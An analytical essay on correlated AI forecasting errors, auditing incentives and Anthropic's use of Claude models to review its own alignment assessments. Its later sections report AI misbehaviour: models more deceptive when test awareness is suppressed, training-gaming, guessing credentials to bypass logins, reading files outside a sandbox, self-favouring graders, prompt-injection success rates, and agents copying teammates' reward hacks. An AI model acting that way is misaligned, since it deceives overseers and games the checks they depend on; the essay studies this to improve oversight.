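| Average lean towards "yes" | 12 points | 7 points | 14 points | not reported |

The second row leaves out 154 questions that all three models answered correctly with extreme confidence, because the models may have seen the outcomes in training. That filter also removes questions that were easy, so it probably makes the models look worse than they were. The community did much better than the models in both rows, although its members could follow the news while a question was open.

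All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes. Their errors were also correlated, at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 for each of the other two pairs, with an average of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

### How much of the correlation is luck

Correlated errors don't by themselves show that two forecasters misjudge the same probabilities. Suppose two perfect forecasters know the exact probability of every event. When both say 70% and the event happens, both are 30 points too low. When it doesn't happen, both are 70 points too high. Their errors have a correlation of 1, though neither has misjudged any probability.

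If q is the true probability, a forecaster's error has two parts:

p − y = (p − q) + (q − y)

A forecaster's total error on a question combines misjudgement and luck. The luck is the same for everyone who forecasts that question, so a correlation between total errors overstates how much of their misjudgement forecasters share.

The community's score allows a rough correction. Luck adds q(1 − q) to the expected score of even a perfect forecaster, so with the community's information it can have contributed no more than about 0.084 on average. The variance of a typical model's error was about 0.16. If luck accounted for the full 0.084, the correlation between the models' misjudgements would be

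(0.77 × 0.16 − 0.084) / (0.16 − 0.084) ≈ 0.5

With no luck, the figure would be 0.77. The real figure probably lies in between, if the models had not seen many of the outcomes. Some of this shared misjudgement may come from the models lacking the community's latest information rather than from poor reasoning.

Spiro contrasts the models' correlation of 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. But luck matters more in some sets of questions than in others, so the comparison needs people and models that answered the same questions. A better test, which the paper does not report, would subtract the community's forecast from each model's forecast and correlate the differences. The outcome would cancel out, though the community's own mistakes would still affect both differences.

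Events whose true probabilities are known would be better still. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game, to test predictions about cause and effect. Researchers can replay a game from the same saved position many times and count how often an event follows. The same method would let them measure each model's misjudgement directly, with very little effect from luck. The result might not apply to warehouse fires, but it would be a cleaner estimate of shared error than 0.77.

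### Whether the bias has spread to people

Spiro also looked for signs that people had started to copy AI forecasts, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Community forecasts did move towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards what eventually happened. Once Spiro adjusted for this, a model forecast 10 points above the community's was associated with a rise of only about 0.2 points in the community's, which was not statistically significant.

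The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the null result is weak evidence that people were not copying. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough for a reliable test, but the paper's standard error implies about 1,300. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and less experienced people may defer to AI more readily.

People may have shared the models' biases. Before ChatGPT, the community leaned too far towards yes on largely the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro takes this as a sign that the models learned human biases from their training data. But the correlation covers only five topics, and the two sets of biases were measured against many of the same outcomes, so luck may also explain part of this result. If Spiro is right, replacing an AI checker with a person would remove less shared error than an insurer might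 hope.

### AI forecasters in 2026

The models in Spiro's study are old, and newer AI forecasters do far better. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

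The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this measures the AI systems against past human performance instead of against people forecasting now. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is reasonable.

Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem because professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions during the same season. Metaculus found that a team of the ten best bots trailed ten professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for the summer. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

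Forecasters can be very accurate overall and still misjudge the same kinds of questions. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters both gave AI only a 5% chance, in the summer of 2026, of solving a Millennium Problem in mathematics that year. AI solved one within months, so a 5% forecast received a Brier score of 0.90. One surprise does not prove that 5% was wrong, but Alexander notes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

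Tournament results may also be a poor guide to how well AI forecasters estimate risk, because many risk estimates are conditional, such as the probability that a fire will spread if the sprinklers fail. Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts there expect gradual improvement.

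### What averaging can remove

The error variance of an average of k equally good forecasts is that of a single forecast divided by their effective number, which leaves this fraction:

1/k + (1 − 1/k)r

Averaging three forecasts at r = 0.77 leaves 0.85 of the variance, a reduction of only 15%. Averaging an unlimited number would remove only 23%. Spiro puts the effective number of the three models at about 1.3, but that is the limit for an unlimited number of models. For three, it is 1/0.85, or 1.18.

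Luck makes averaging look less useful than it is, because no forecaster can remove it. If luck contributed the full 0.084, averaging the three models would remove nearly a third of the variance due to misjudgement. The average would still be 11 points too high, because averaging does not correct the models' shared lean.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the squared error of an average forecast exactly equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their average squared distance from the combined forecast. Suppose two models forecast 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 10 points from the combined forecast of 70%, so the combined forecast's squared error is 0.10 − 0.01, or 0.09. This is lower than the average of the two models' errors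 but higher than the better model's error. If both models had given the same forecast, combining them would not have reduced the error.

Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic tried 101 ways of choosing five forecasts from five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination included Grok 4, which ranked only third by itself but whose predictions were the least similar to those of the other leading models. Leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, since each could largely replace the other. The researchers chose and scored the best combination on the same questions, so its advantage would probably shrink on new ones.

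Their procedure also kept every combined forecast between 5% and 95%. That makes sense for tournament questions, where confident mistakes are heavily penalized, but such a system could never report a fire risk of 1 in 1,000. A good tournament record is little evidence that it can distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000.

### Choosing the weights

A plain average of AI forecasts can be very inaccurate. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for probabilities without letting them search the web. On 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, the average of their forecasts scored 0.313 (lower is better), worse than always answering 50%. A statistical model with weights learned from 160 earlier questions scored 0.241.

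The learned weights tended to be larger for models whose errors were less correlated with the others', and were almost unrelated to individual accuracy. Nine models received negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast. The weighted forecast beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so the gain came from large improvements on a minority of them.

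Peng and colleagues tested whether two weaker models can beat a stronger one. They compared 70 AI forecasters in 16 groups and learned separate weights for every pair of weaker models. In 11 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the best single forecaster. But only 28% of all pairs did so, so an insurer would have to know which pair to choose. Adding a third model helped slightly, and adding a fourth or fifth did not help further.

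Other tests found less benefit from combining forecasts. In the venture-forecasting tournament of *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), combinations rarely beat the best individual forecaster and often did worse when they included weak ones. Metaculus found in spring 2026 that teams of two to ten leading bots performed about equally well, and that teams of thirty or more were clearly worse. According to Wilson, all 274 bots combined trailed the professionals by 12 points that summer, compared with 0.26 points for the top ten. Combining forecasts seems to work best with a few strong forecasters that make different mistakes.

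An insurer would have trouble finding such a group for rare fires, because the methods that choose weights need many resolved questions. It could learn the weights from small fires and hope that the same models are reliable about large ones, or it could give each forecaster different evidence. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites research in which AI forecasters given different evidence avoided herding and made more substantive revisions than those that shared the same evidence.

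### Checking probabilities against one another

An auditor can find some mistakes without observing any outcomes, because related probabilities have to be consistent. If an estimator puts the chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 each year, its estimate for ten years should be about 1 in 1,000. If it gives 1 in 100 instead, at least one of the two estimates is wrong. This check extends the contradiction test for true-or-false claims to probabilities.

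The check can also show how to improve the estimates. Suppose an estimator gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. The two forecasts' Brier scores will total 0.52 (0.16 plus 0.36) whether or not the event happens. Changing both forecasts to 50% would lower the total to 0.50 in either case. For any inconsistent set of probabilities, there is a consistent set with a better total Brier score under every possible outcome.

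Such a check would reveal the models' lean towards yes for some causes but not others. If a model adds 12 points to whatever a question proposes, its answers to "Will there be a fire?" and "Will there be no fire?" will add up to 124%. If it instead overestimates how common fires are, its second answer will be too low by as much as its first is too high, and the total will be 100%.

Like the contradiction test, this check can't detect when checkers share a faulty fire database, because their estimates can all be consistent with each other and still be ten times too low.

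### Paying checkers to predict one another

Economists have also designed payment schemes for judgements that nobody can verify. In *peer prediction*, a checker's pay depends on how well its report predicts another checker's report on the same case. Suppose 20% of risk estimates contain a fault, and each checker flags 80% of the faulty estimates and 10% of the sound ones. If two checkers make independent errors, the second has a 57% chance of flagging an estimate that the first flagged and a 14% chance of flagging one that the first approved.

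The scheme treats each report as one of these two forecasts and gives it a Brier score, where lower is better. A checker that has found a fault has an expected score of 0.25 if it reports the fault and 0.43 if it hides it. Honest reporting therefore scores better, even though nobody ever learns whether the fault was real.

The calculation assumes that the other checker is honest and that the two checkers' errors are independent. If both checkers approve everything without looking, each scores about 0.02, whereas honest checkers average about 0.15. Some versions of peer prediction compare agreement on the same case with agreement across different cases, so blanket approval scores zero.

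Errors that checkers share are harder to remove. Suppose one checker has its own fire records and correctly flags the estimate of 1 in 10,000, while the other relies on the faulty database and approves it. The correct checker scores 0.32, but it would have scored 0.02 if it had also approved the estimate, and lower scores are better. A checker that knows which database the others use can therefore earn more by repeating their mistake. Comparing agreement across cases doesn't help, because the checkers agree on the estimates that the database gets wrong.

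### Simulated experts in a cyber risk model

Some risk models already use AI-generated probabilities. The nonprofit SaferAI has modeled how AI could increase the harm from cyberattacks in nine scenarios. Each model multiplies the frequency of attacks by their chance of success and the damage they cause. The models require thousands of estimates, more than human experts could easily supply. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its study, and nine took part.

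According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), SaferAI produced the rest by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five experts with different skills. Each simulated expert considers what an AI system of a given ability could do, makes an initial estimate of how much it would help an attacker, and examines the range of uncertainty.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes four tests that SaferAI ran before relying on these estimates. The first tested whether the model could judge the difficulty of hacking tasks in the Cybench benchmark by predicting, from their descriptions, how long people had taken to solve them. The second tested whether estimates of the help to attackers rose as an AI system solved harder tasks. The third varied the attackers' abilities and the strength of the defences to see whether the estimates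 moved in the right direction. The fourth compared trends in the estimates with those from groups of human experts. The model picked up differences in task difficulty, and its risk estimates rose with AI ability.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tested similar AI panels on three cybersecurity benchmarks, compared them with human experts, and described the results as encouraging. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also found such evidence promising and recommended using simulated experts in the same kind of structured process as human experts.

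These tests show more about the ranking of the estimates than about their size. If a panel's estimates of attackers' success were all ten times too low, they could still rise with AI ability, fall with better defences and correlate perfectly with human estimates. The Cybench test uses real outcomes, but those outcomes are solving times, not probabilities of a successful attack.

The five experts also share a model. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, as repeated answers from one model did in Chen's tests, the panel is equivalent to about 1.2 independent experts. Different expert descriptions might lower the correlation, but someone would have to measure it to find out.

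Shared error is particularly harmful in a model that multiplies its inputs. If the same AI overestimates the frequency, success rate and damage of attacks by 50% each, the final risk estimate is about 3.4 times the correct value. Independent errors would sometimes offset one another.

SaferAI had one cybersecurity expert review every AI-generated estimate for implausible values. This can catch absurd numbers, but an expert who sees the AI's estimate first may accept a wrong one that looks familiar. A stronger test would be to ask the AI panel to estimate rates that companies have recorded but not published, such as how often their staff fall for simulated phishing emails. The panel could not have learned those figures in training, so comparing its answers with the records would show whether its estimates are generally too high or too low.

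## An AI model's review of another model's risk assessment at Anthropic

SaferAI had a human expert review its AI-generated risk estimates. In April 2026, Anthropic did the reverse and had an AI model review a risk assessment that its own researchers had drafted. This *alignment assessment* covers misbehaviour such as lying, helping with misuse or working around restrictions. It was part of the *system card* for a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. A system card reports how the company tested a model and what it found.

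The assessment supports a vague risk estimate. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026) quotes Anthropic as rating the alignment risk "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". "Very low" has no probability attached, so a checker can't give it a Brier score or test its calibration, and can only examine the evidence and reasoning behind it.

### What Anthropic asked the reviewer

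The reviewer was Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had announced nine days earlier and decided not to release publicly. Anthropic gave it a near-final draft and access to internal discussions on Slack. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), a blog post, quotes the prompt, in which Anthropic asked whether the draft was a broadly accurate summary of the company's internal investigations, and whether it misrepresented anything or left out important concerns.

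Mythos Preview judged the draft "a fair summary" that disclosed the three issues staff had discussed most. The first was that Opus 4.7 showed more awareness that it might be in a test, and the second was that it did worse than before on some kinds of misuse. The third was that it became more deceptive when researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested. This increase was slightly larger than in earlier models, though Anthropic called it modest. It matters for the risk rating because a model that is more honest when it suspects a test will look safer than it is.

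The review also had criticisms. Some points in the draft's opening summary were "milder" than the detailed sections behind them. The draft's writers had worked under time pressure and wanted more time to explain the results on test awareness. They also had less evidence from use inside the company than for some earlier models. Anthropic published the review and broadly agreed with it, according to allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026).

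JPMorgan's task force also found signs that time pressure had affected a model review, but it reported them a year later, after the losses. Anthropic's readers learned about the pressure on the day of the release.

### Four later reviews

Anthropic repeated the exercise for at least four more releases, the last of them on September 1, 2026:

| Model assessed | Reviewer | Main reservations | Anthropic's response |
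|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (April) | Mythos Preview | Mild summary, time pressure, limited evidence from internal use | Broadly agreed |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Mythos Preview | No test for gaming the training process | Agreed that it would ideally report better measurements |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June) | Mythos Preview | No account of problems fixed during development or of why some measures got worse | Broadly agreed, but found the tone slightly too warm |
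| Opus 5 (July) | Mythos 5 | Nothing on how the model manages other agents; overconfidence understated | Broadly agreed and planned new tests |
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (September) | Mythos 5 | Related incidents and some known gaps in testing left out | Agreed with the conclusions, defended the omissions |

During training, Opus 4.8 had increasingly speculated about how a grader would score its answers. Anthropic concluded that this had not made the model's outward behaviour worse. In May, Mythos Preview criticised the assessment because no evaluation specifically tested for "training-gaming", which means acting to satisfy the grader instead of doing what the task intends. Anthropic accepts the point in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8.

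Anthropic also discovered that, unless told otherwise, its reviewer, Mythos Preview, found messages about its earlier review of Opus 4.7 and wrote a very similar review. A second review produced this way adds little to the first. Anthropic now asks the reviewer to avoid these discussions and tells it where they are likely to appear. Removing the reviewer's access to them would be safer because it would not rely on the reviewer following that instruction.

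In its June review of Mythos 5, Mythos Preview wrote about "my alignment properties", as if it were reviewing itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 points out the mistake. Anthropic also thought the review was more positive in tone than the reviewer's own list of candidate concerns seemed to justify. Anthropic printed the review without the list, so readers cannot judge how much the reviewer toned down.

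The July review found the clearest gaps. Internal reports suggested that Opus 5, when directing other AI agents, could pass their claims on to users without verifying them, and the draft did not discuss this. The draft also understated internal measurements of how often the model made confident claims and then retracted them. The published review in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 ends by saying that revisions followed, but does not list them.

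Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 acknowledges that the company's main automated audit still has relatively thin coverage of situations with several agents. The July review had recommended disclosing this limitation. Disclosure is useful, but the coverage was still thin in September.

In that month's review, Mythos 5 compared some of the draft's figures with the underlying data and found they matched. Its reservations were about what Anthropic had left out. For example, the list of blind spots did not mention that the audit had few scenarios for certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of tests to characterise well.

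The audit runs about 4,100 sessions per model. If a behaviour never appears in them, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 1 in 1,400 sessions, by the rule of three. A behaviour that occurs in 1 session in 10,000 has a 66% chance of never appearing in the audit. The sessions deliberately cover unusual situations, so they may provoke bad behaviour more often than ordinary use does, but nobody can calculate a rate for ordinary use from them.

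Anthropic has not reported that any of the five reviews changed its risk rating. The drafts may have been fair each time, or the reviewer may have been too lenient.

### Would the reviewer reject a misleading draft?

Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on system cards, objects that Anthropic asked Mythos Preview only whether the draft matched the company's internal findings, not whether those findings were right. Mowshowitz also doubts that the prompt made the model feel free to say what it thought. The later prompts somewhat support this doubt. In them, Anthropic says it wants to publish the reviewer's opinion and asks the reviewer to leave out commercially sensitive information, details that could help with misuse, and claims that Anthropic could not confidently stand behind.

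Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, defends the narrow question in an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes. He argues that outsiders cannot read the company's Slack, but may know enough about a model's character to trust its verdict on a claim that depends on private information. The verdict would mislead them only if Anthropic lied about the model's answer. Thomas thinks such a lie is easier to rule out than bias in the company's own judgement of a messy question.

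This is a good argument for using a model to check whether a company is reporting its findings honestly, but it depends on the model objecting to a dishonest draft. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris suggested testing whether it would by giving it versions of the summary that are unreasonable to various degrees.

The test matters because approval is weak evidence if the reviewer approves nearly everything. Suppose one draft in ten is misleading, and the reviewer approves 95% of honest drafts. If it also approves 80% of misleading drafts, its approval lowers the chance that a draft is misleading from 10% to only 8.6%. If it approves 20% of misleading drafts, the chance falls to 2.3%. If the reviewer rejected all 30 distorted drafts in a test, its miss rate for that kind of distortion would be below about 10% by the rule of three. Anthropic reports no such test alongside the later reviews.

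### How much of the testing Claude models did

The reviewer checks a report whose evidence comes partly from other Claude models. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts to study Opus 4.8's behaviour during training. Tools running on Opus 4.7 summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers then reviewed the summaries and related transcripts. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did the same job for Mythos 5. For Opus 5, automated summaries covered more than a million transcripts.

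In the September assessment, Opus 4.8 judged whether Mythos 5.1 had cheated on training tasks and whether it had reasoned about being graded. In the automated audit, one AI model probes the model being tested in a simulated scenario, and another scores the result on several dozen measures.

Anthropic does not say what share of the work was automated. The tests for the Mythos 5.1 assessment generated tens of thousands of transcripts, and its researchers read hundreds, so people probably read only a few percent.

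People who read only what an AI has flagged cannot catch what it misses. If the screening model flags 70% of the worrying transcripts and researchers recognise 95% of those, together they catch about 67%. Even perfect researchers would catch only 70%. Researchers could estimate how much the screening misses by also reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

Manual review caught an important fault while Mythos 5.1 was in training. Some tasks began at a login screen but gave the model no password, and the training process rewarded it for guessing one or getting around the login in more drastic ways. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use training environments. It found that about half either rewarded cheating or left an accessible way to cheat, and it temporarily removed these from future training runs.

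Earlier automated checks had missed these faults because Anthropic ran the checks with older, less capable models, which could not find some of the loopholes, and did not recheck old environments after improving the process. It has since found that weaker models catch more of the loopholes if they get much more computing time and better instructions. So a checker that shares no blind spot with the model it checks can still miss a fault because it is too weak or has too little time.

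### The test for favouritism

Anthropic has tested whether Claude models score transcripts higher when told that Claude wrote them. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that this information raised scores by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5, an earlier model, showed clear favouritism, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

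Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded slightly more leniently when told that Claude was the author, the first model to show this bias since Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 wrote the September review, so this result does not count against that review, but it would matter if Mythos 5.1 reviewed a later model.

A small effect in this test does not show that the judge is accurate. Let q be the score that a transcript deserves, b the judge's error on transcripts of that kind, and f the bonus for Claude's name:

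score with the label = q + b + f

score without the label = q + b

Subtracting one from the other cancels b and leaves f. The test can therefore show no favouritism even if every Claude model overlooks a certain kind of deception and scores it 3 points too high.

The test may also underestimate f. Mowshowitz argues that Claude models now recognise Claude's writing without being told. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of the unlabelled transcripts and gives those the bonus too. The measured difference is then 0.1f, so a real bonus of 1 point would appear as 0.1 points, well within the result for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suggests having Claude grade transcripts from both Claude and other companies' models, then comparing its relative scores with those of a different judge.

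### Judges from one family

The error b is the more serious concern when one model family does so much of the testing. Evaluators from the same family may agree because they share assumptions about what counts as a fault. The login problem shows how this could happen. In a follow-up test, every production Claude model tried to guess credentials in 100% of the tasks. A judge that would have done the same may not count this as a fault. Anthropic did not test that directly, but it reports that automated classifiers often struggle to decide what counts as cheating in such tasks.

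In the September review, Mythos 5 wrote that it was "a different model from the ones this system card evaluates". That means it was not marking its own work, but the two models have the same maker and may share training data and methods.

Replacing the reviewer with another company's model might help less than it seems, since Kohli found error correlations between model families nearly as high as those within them. It would also require Anthropic to let a competitor's model read its internal messages. Anthropic could instead keep Claude reviewing confidential material and have outsiders grade a sample of the transcripts, which would show whether Claude judges are systematically lenient about certain faults.

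### What outside testers found

In July, Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk as "very low". In September, it raised the rating to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, discussed in its August 2026 Risk Report, had made Anthropic less certain. External evaluators caught these incidents, which Anthropic's internal alignment tests had missed.

Comparing a draft with internal messages cannot reveal an incident that nobody inside the company has noticed. This is a limit of the task and not necessarily of the model, because a perfect reviewer with the same instructions would have missed it too.

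An outside partner also found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it, in one of thousands of trials. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing, apparently without anyone noticing. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity because the model did not hide its actions or change anything outside the test.

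Another outside firm, Gray Swan, found a mistake in its own tests of whether hidden instructions can hijack a model. Extended reasoning had been left on in runs labelled as having it off. In one set of computer tasks, the published success rate for attacks on Opus 5 without extended reasoning rose from 0.39% in July to 3.57% after the correction. The September tests also counted answers from backup models, so the mistake may not explain the whole ninefold difference. The AI reviewer would have had little chance to catch this error, because Anthropic asked it to review only the alignment section, and these figures were in another part of the system card.

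METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 and reported findings consistent with Anthropic's view that both models remain well below the level of its human researchers in AI research and development.

Outside testers do not see everything either. The partner that reported the sandbox incident could not have told readers how Anthropic had classified it internally. Readers learned from Mythos 5's September review that staff had grouped the incident with two other observations, which the system card covered only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that both observations came from external partners, whose approval it needed before describing them, and that neither was as concerning as the sandbox incident.

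Mowshowitz suggests combining the two kinds of access by letting selected outsiders question Mythos at length while it can read internal material, with monitoring to prevent leaks. The outsiders could ask about incidents they had found themselves, and Mythos could look for related ones that Anthropic had left out of its draft.

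## Incentives to report faults in Gujarat audits and AI agent networks

Outside testers caught incidents at Anthropic that the company's own tests had missed. But an outside auditor can find a fault and leave it out of the report, especially if the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Such omissions are hard to measure because they look like honest mistakes. Four economists measured them in the Indian state of Gujarat by repeating the auditors' measurements and comparing the results.

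### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires a private auditor, who must visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and water, and send the readings to the state regulator. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, which suggests that some auditors never took all the measurements.

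*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the regulator on 473 plants. The 240 plants in the control group kept hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then *back-checked* a random 20% of the readings by arriving unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

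In the control group, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% exceeded it in the back-checks. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported 28.8% of readings as compliant. In the treated group the rate was 23.4 points lower, or about 5%. Since 44% of the control group's back-check readings broke a limit, its auditors missed or hid about 65% of violations, compared with about 14% in the treated group. (Both figures assume that auditors rarely reported a clean reading as a violation.)

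Some audit firms worked in both the treatment and control groups at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a treated plant. This suggests that the auditors in the control group did not lack skill. A second auditor working under the control group's terms would probably have hidden many of the same violations. Incentives can therefore cause shared error even among auditors who use different equipment and never meet.

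The treated plants also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's about six months after the last audits. The reductions came from the worst polluters, which were the plants most likely to lose their electricity or receive a closure notice. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few control plants had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduced the estimated effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limits did not rise significantly.

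### What each part of the reform contributed

Every treated plant got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The best evidence for a single part is that when accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported at treated plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. The timing is consistent with an effect of accuracy pay, though something else could have changed at the same moment.

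The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Late in the experiment, the researchers began back-checking control plants too, without telling the auditors. Audit firms with a recently back-checked client then reported more accurately at control plants, apparently because they realised someone might check their work there too.

The higher fee probably did little by itself. An auditor could have kept the extra money and still invented the readings, and firms that earned the higher fee at treated plants continued to misreport at control plants. There is no separate evidence on random assignment, but there are good reasons to think it mattered. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have continued to bring in business. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another, since random assignment would also fail if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

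The regulator adopted part of the package in 2015, when new guidelines required random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials of anti-poverty policies. The experiment lasted only two years, so it does not show whether auditors would eventually have got around the reform, for example by colluding with the back-checkers.

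A back-check works well for pollution because a second person can measure the same chimney two weeks later. Nobody can measure the probability of a warehouse fire, so an insurer could back-check only the observable inputs to the estimate, such as whether the sprinklers listed in the data exist and work.

### Why a reward for each fault can fail

Under Gujarat's accuracy pay, an auditor gained nothing by reporting more violations than the back-checks found. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a game-theory model to show how a simpler scheme, paying auditors for every fault they catch, can backfire.

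In the model, a government wants private auditors to catch AI companies that neglect safety, but it can't tell a careful auditor from a careless one. Careful auditing costs 1 unit more than careless auditing. In the main example, a careful auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a careless one never does. Companies know which kind of auditor they have before they decide how to behave. There are 50 auditors and 50 companies, and each tends to copy peers that earn more.

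The government can offer what the model's 2023 preprint calls a bounty, a payment for each unsafe company that an auditor catches. Alternatively, it can pay every auditor and take the money back from any that miss an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues call this second scheme "vigilant incentives". With a payment of 1.2 units, the auditor's expected profit depends on how the companies behave:

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, careful auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Vigilant pay, careful auditor | Vigilant pay, careless auditor |
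|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The bounty for catching unsafe companies fails in the long run. A careful auditor deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it pays for expensive tools but collects no bounties. Auditors then stop investing in those tools, and companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty doesn't solve this, because an auditor still earns nothing when there are no unsafe companies to find.

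Vigilant pay works in the first row because it rewards an auditor for deterring unsafe behaviour. A careless auditor gets the same payment at first but has to return it when the government discovers the unsafe company. The scheme does not keep every auditor careful, because careless auditors earn more than careful ones if companies stay safe for a long time regardless of who audits them, as the last row shows. Unsafe behaviour can then return.

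Software companies successfully use bounties to pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Bova and colleagues explain that these companies offer the bounties themselves and generally face no punishment when someone finds a flaw. They therefore have little reason to change their behaviour when a skilled bug hunter arrives.

### The conditions for vigilant pay

The payment has to exceed

c / (1 − p²)

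where c is the extra cost of careful auditing and p is a careless auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company. The chance is squared because companies compete in pairs, and the auditor keeps the money only if it catches both when both are unsafe. With p at zero, the payment must be more than 1 unit, and with p at 0.6 it must be more than about 1.56. A very large payment has a cost of its own in the model, because auditors then slow down companies even where the risk is low enough that society would prefer faster development.

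Careful auditors must also catch enough unsafe companies to make safety the better choice. If companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does, careful auditing loses money, as the table's second row shows. The scheme weakens when there are only 10 companies instead of 50, and it fails if the government pays 20% of the money as bounties. The model also leaves out secret rewards that companies might give auditors for approving them, which could outweigh anything the government offers.

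For rare harms, the hardest condition to meet is that the government has to discover what the auditor missed. The model takes this for granted. Suppose instead that a missed fault comes to light with probability m, and that careful auditors miss nothing. A careless auditor then keeps the payment g with probability 1 − m, so careful work pays only if

g > c / m

The insurer with 100 warehouses and a fire estimate that is ten times too low has about a 10% chance of a fire in any year. If only a fire can expose the mistake, the payment must be more than ten times the cost of careful work. If the insurer also plants faults in some estimates that expose half of the careless checkers, the required payment drops to about twice that cost.

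### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Gujarat's reform and the Bova model both change what an auditor gains by hiding a fault. AI agents can also start to break a rule simply because they have seen another agent break it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, each a separate run of an AI model. *Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

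Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The agent was told not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the problem. A cheating agent made the test pass, usually with code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

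When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams whose shared file contained each teammate's code from the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

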